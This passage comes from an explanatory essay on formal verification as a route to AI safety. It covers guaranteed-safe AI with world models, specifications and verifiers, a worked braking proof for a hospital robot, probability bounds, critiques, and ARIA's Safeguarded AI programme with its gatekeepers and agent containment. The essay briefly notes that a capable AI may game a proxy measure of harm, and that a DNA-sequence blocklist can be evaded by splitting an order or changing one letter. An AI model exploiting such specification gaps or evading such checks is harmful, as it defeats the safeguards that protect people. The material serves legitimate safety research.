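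Closeness in pixel values also differs from closeness in meaning. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, a white sticker on a red sign changes some values by far more than ε, so the proof doesn't cover the resulting image. A slight camera movement can do the same to values at the edges of the sign. A much larger ε wouldn't solve this, because the set would then include images that no longer show the sign.

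### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A specification for a whole vehicle can be easier to write than one for its camera software. "The car does not hit anything" is about positions and speeds, which can be described formally. But proving it requires assumptions about how the car, the road and other people behave.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to make AI systems safe in this way, with a quantitative guarantee for every sufficiently dangerous system. Three components produce the guarantee. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification in the model. This fits the general form of verification, A, S ⊢ P, with the world model as A, the AI system as S and the safety specification as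 P. The guarantee may be weaker than a proof of P, such as an upper limit on the probability that P fails.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives two examples for each component.

| Component | Place in A, S ⊢ P | A weak version | An ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Part of A | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to agree with the laws of physics |
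| Safety specification | P | Rules in ordinary language that an AI system interprets | A formal statement of everything people want, in every context |
| Verifier | Derives P from A and S | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

To see how the components work together, suppose a neural network steers a delivery robot around a hospital. Nobody can prove much about the network, so the engineers add a simple program that can override it. The robot's sensor measures the distance d to the nearest person ten times a second, and whenever d is 4.5 metres or less, the program brakes until the robot stops. The robot may start again only when d is more than 4.5 metres.

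The safety specification is that the robot is never moving when it touches a person. The world model contains three assumptions:

- The robot's speed is at most 2 metres per second, and full braking reduces it by at least 2 metres per second every second.
- People move at up to 3 metres per second, in any direction and at any time.
- The sensor measures d correctly.

The robot starts at rest. The proof uses the invariant that, at every reading taken while the robot is moving and not yet braking, d is more than 4 metres. When the robot sets off, d is more than 4.5 metres. In the tenth of a second before the next reading, the robot covers at most 0.2 metres and the person at most 0.3 metres, so d is still more than 4. If the new reading is above 4.5, the same argument applies again. If not, the robot brakes. It stops within one second and one metre, and in that second the person can cover at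 most 3 metres, so the gap shrinks by at most 4 metres. The gap was more than 4 metres when braking began, so they have not touched by the time the robot stops.

The proof does not depend on the neural network, which can request any movement. This answers Hatfield-Dodds's objection about the size of networks, at least when a simple program can prevent the harm. The second assumption also shows how to include people in a world model without predicting what they will do. It allows every movement up to a certain speed without assigning probabilities, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend for human behaviour. The drawback is that the robot also stops for people who were never going to walk into it.

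If a nurse runs at 5 metres per second, or a wet floor halves the braking, the theorem no longer applies. The third assumption, that the sensor measures d correctly, is the hardest to justify. Someone 2 metres away may be hidden behind a door, and if the sensor is a camera with its own network, the assumption raises the same problem as recognising a stop sign. The specification also has gaps, since a robot that never moves would satisfy it, as would one that parks in front of a fire exit.

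### How much a probability limit is worth

Nobody can be certain that such assumptions always hold, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The robot takes 288,000 readings in an eight-hour shift. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only about a 75 percent chance of a safe shift. For a 99.9 percent chance, ε has to be about 3.5 in a billion.

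Engineers can gather evidence for a limit like that. If none of the assumptions fails in about 3,000 shifts, they can have 95 percent confidence that the assumptions fail in at most one shift in a thousand. A hospital with ten robots could record that many shifts in less than a year, but the result applies to later shifts only if they resemble the earlier ones. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that people may behave differently once they get used to a machine, for instance by driving more aggressively around autonomous cars. Engineers cannot run a comparable series of trials for a model of a rare disaster, such as an engineered epidemic.

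### Hardware that demands a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue more boldly that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling AI systems more capable than people, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. They want powerful hardware to run only software that comes with a proof of its safety, and they extend the idea to drones, laboratories and factories. For example, if terrorists designed a virus with AI, DNA-synthesis machines would not make it without a proof that it was safe.

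They generally don't expect the deployed software to be neural networks. AI would discover a method, and people or other AI systems would turn it into ordinary code that they could verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described what he called a toy example. A network had learnt to add numbers, an automatic tool extracted the method as Python code, and his team proved in Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, which don't include adding numbers.

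The claim that AI cannot fake a proof holds only if the checker is correct, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed. Using several checkers reduces the risk of accepting a false proof. Specifications are the bigger problem. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a system that meets this specification could still let in someone with a stolen password.

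### Can anyone define harm?

The robot's specification replaced harm with something measurable, contact while moving. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the general idea of harm is vague and that such substitutes can fail. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop doing so when a capable AI system searches for ways to satisfy it.

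Chatbots are much harder to specify than robots, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next. A specification could instead forbid a chatbot to give advice that it believes to be harmful, but proving that the chatbot complies would require a reliable way to find out what it believes. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an August 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson asks whether a genuine photograph counts as misinformation when somebody uses it in a misleading context. The answer can depend on a caption that another person adds later.

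Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should aim for. They suggest using several specifications at once, or cautious ones that rule out some harmless actions along with harmful ones. They also expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates differ. The TiCoder study gives some support to this last idea, but nobody has shown that a language model can write a specification for harm.

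### Models of cells, bodies and societies

Dickson's first objection, which is close to Fetzer's, is that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues can accept this, because they offer guarantees only relative to a world model. They disagree with Dickson about how good that model can be. Dickson expects guarantees about, at best, rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods.

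His best evidence comes from biology. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and predicting what a new virus would do to that body could require simulating years. Hatfield-Dodds said that a proof that a piece of DNA is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

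A reader of Dickson's essay objected that the actual proposals are narrower, and quoted Dalrymple and colleagues' example of machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If L is a list of dangerous sequences, the specification is

the machine makes s → no sequence in L occurs in s

This specification needs no model of the body because, like the one for Naur's formatter, it concerns strings of letters. It is much weaker than "makes nothing harmful". It permits a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed, or a listed one with a single letter changed, and a customer could order a listed sequence in two halves and join them. The reader was right about this example. But Tegmark and Omohundro did ask for proofs that designs are safe for humans, and nobody has shown how to obtain one.

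Even a perfect model must be given the state from which events begin. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, since the answer also depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts from data and allow for the remaining uncertainty. Dickson replies that collecting the data is often the hardest part. A Google team produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping one millionth of a human brain, so mapping a whole brain at the same rate would produce 1.4 million petabytes. This objection matters little for the hospital robot, because its proof requires only an initial speed and distance.

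A different worry is that our theories of physics may be revised. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought that a proof of safety could then lose its relevance. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate within certain conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. Their answer is convincing for ordinary machines, since Newton's laws still predict braking distances well even though Einstein revised them.

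They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because such a system needs only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan it might try. People also need to be able to check the world model behind a guarantee, and the system's own model could consist of weights that nobody can inspect.

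Hatfield-Dodds argued that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model fits reality. Moving the problem helps a great deal for the hospital robot, because engineers can measure brakes and walking speeds, while nobody can check every response of a neural network. A world model for a chatbot that talks to millions of people would have to describe those people and much of society, and nobody knows how to check that.

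### What modelling has achieved

Models of physical systems have made engineering much safer. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. Dickson accepts that such models are useful but points out that they give estimates, not guarantees. He would find claims about AI much more reasonable if they promised only rough failure rates. Many of the guarantees Dalrymple and colleagues describe are limits on probability, so their position on this point is closer to his than he suggests.

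Dickson uses the example of the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal verification tool on the landing software, but the tool did not cover parachutes, dust or broken transistors. By his figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40. He also notes that, despite huge investment, autonomous cars don't come with proofs that they will not crash.

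Proofs about physical motion do exist. Katz and colleagues cite earlier work by Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and others, who combined a collision-avoidance table from the ACAS X family with a model of how aircraft move to look for regions of inputs in which collisions cannot occur. Dalrymple and colleagues can cite such cases as evidence that their method works when a few equations describe the surroundings well, but they have no comparable example for medicine, politics or conversation.

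### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme designed by David Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in the physical world under mathematical guarantees. Governments and companies might then agree to use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a verified system that checks the AI's actions, as the braking program does for the robot. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams would work on ways to obtain such guarantees.

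ARIA has since changed the programme, moving £18 million from training specialised AI models to building open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that the programme changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

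The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that a planned second round of projects on physical systems will not go ahead. ARIA is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and on code that runs on millions of Android devices. The existing projects on physical systems will finish, including one that models drug manufacturers' supply chains after interviews with more than 80 people who work in them.

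ARIA attributes this change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of better computer security, and it still funds research on modelling physical systems. Critics might still see the change as an admission that the physical world is too hard to model. Fewer projects will now test the most disputed part of the proposal, because cybersecurity depends mainly on models of processors and programming languages, which are much easier to check than models of people.

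Ammann's evidence that verification works in practice also comes from security. In an American military research programme, attackers failed to break into verified components, including seL4, on real vehicles such as a crewed helicopter. That shows the proofs kept intruders out, but not that the helicopter would fly safely.

ARIA is also accepting applications for further security projects. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each verified system. Such attacks can reveal false assumptions that a proof checker cannot detect. Ammann expects proofs to become so easy to produce that trust will depend mainly on specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions in both. The programme ends in late 2027. One of the open questions she lists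 for it is how quickly these methods can spread from cybersecurity to other fields.
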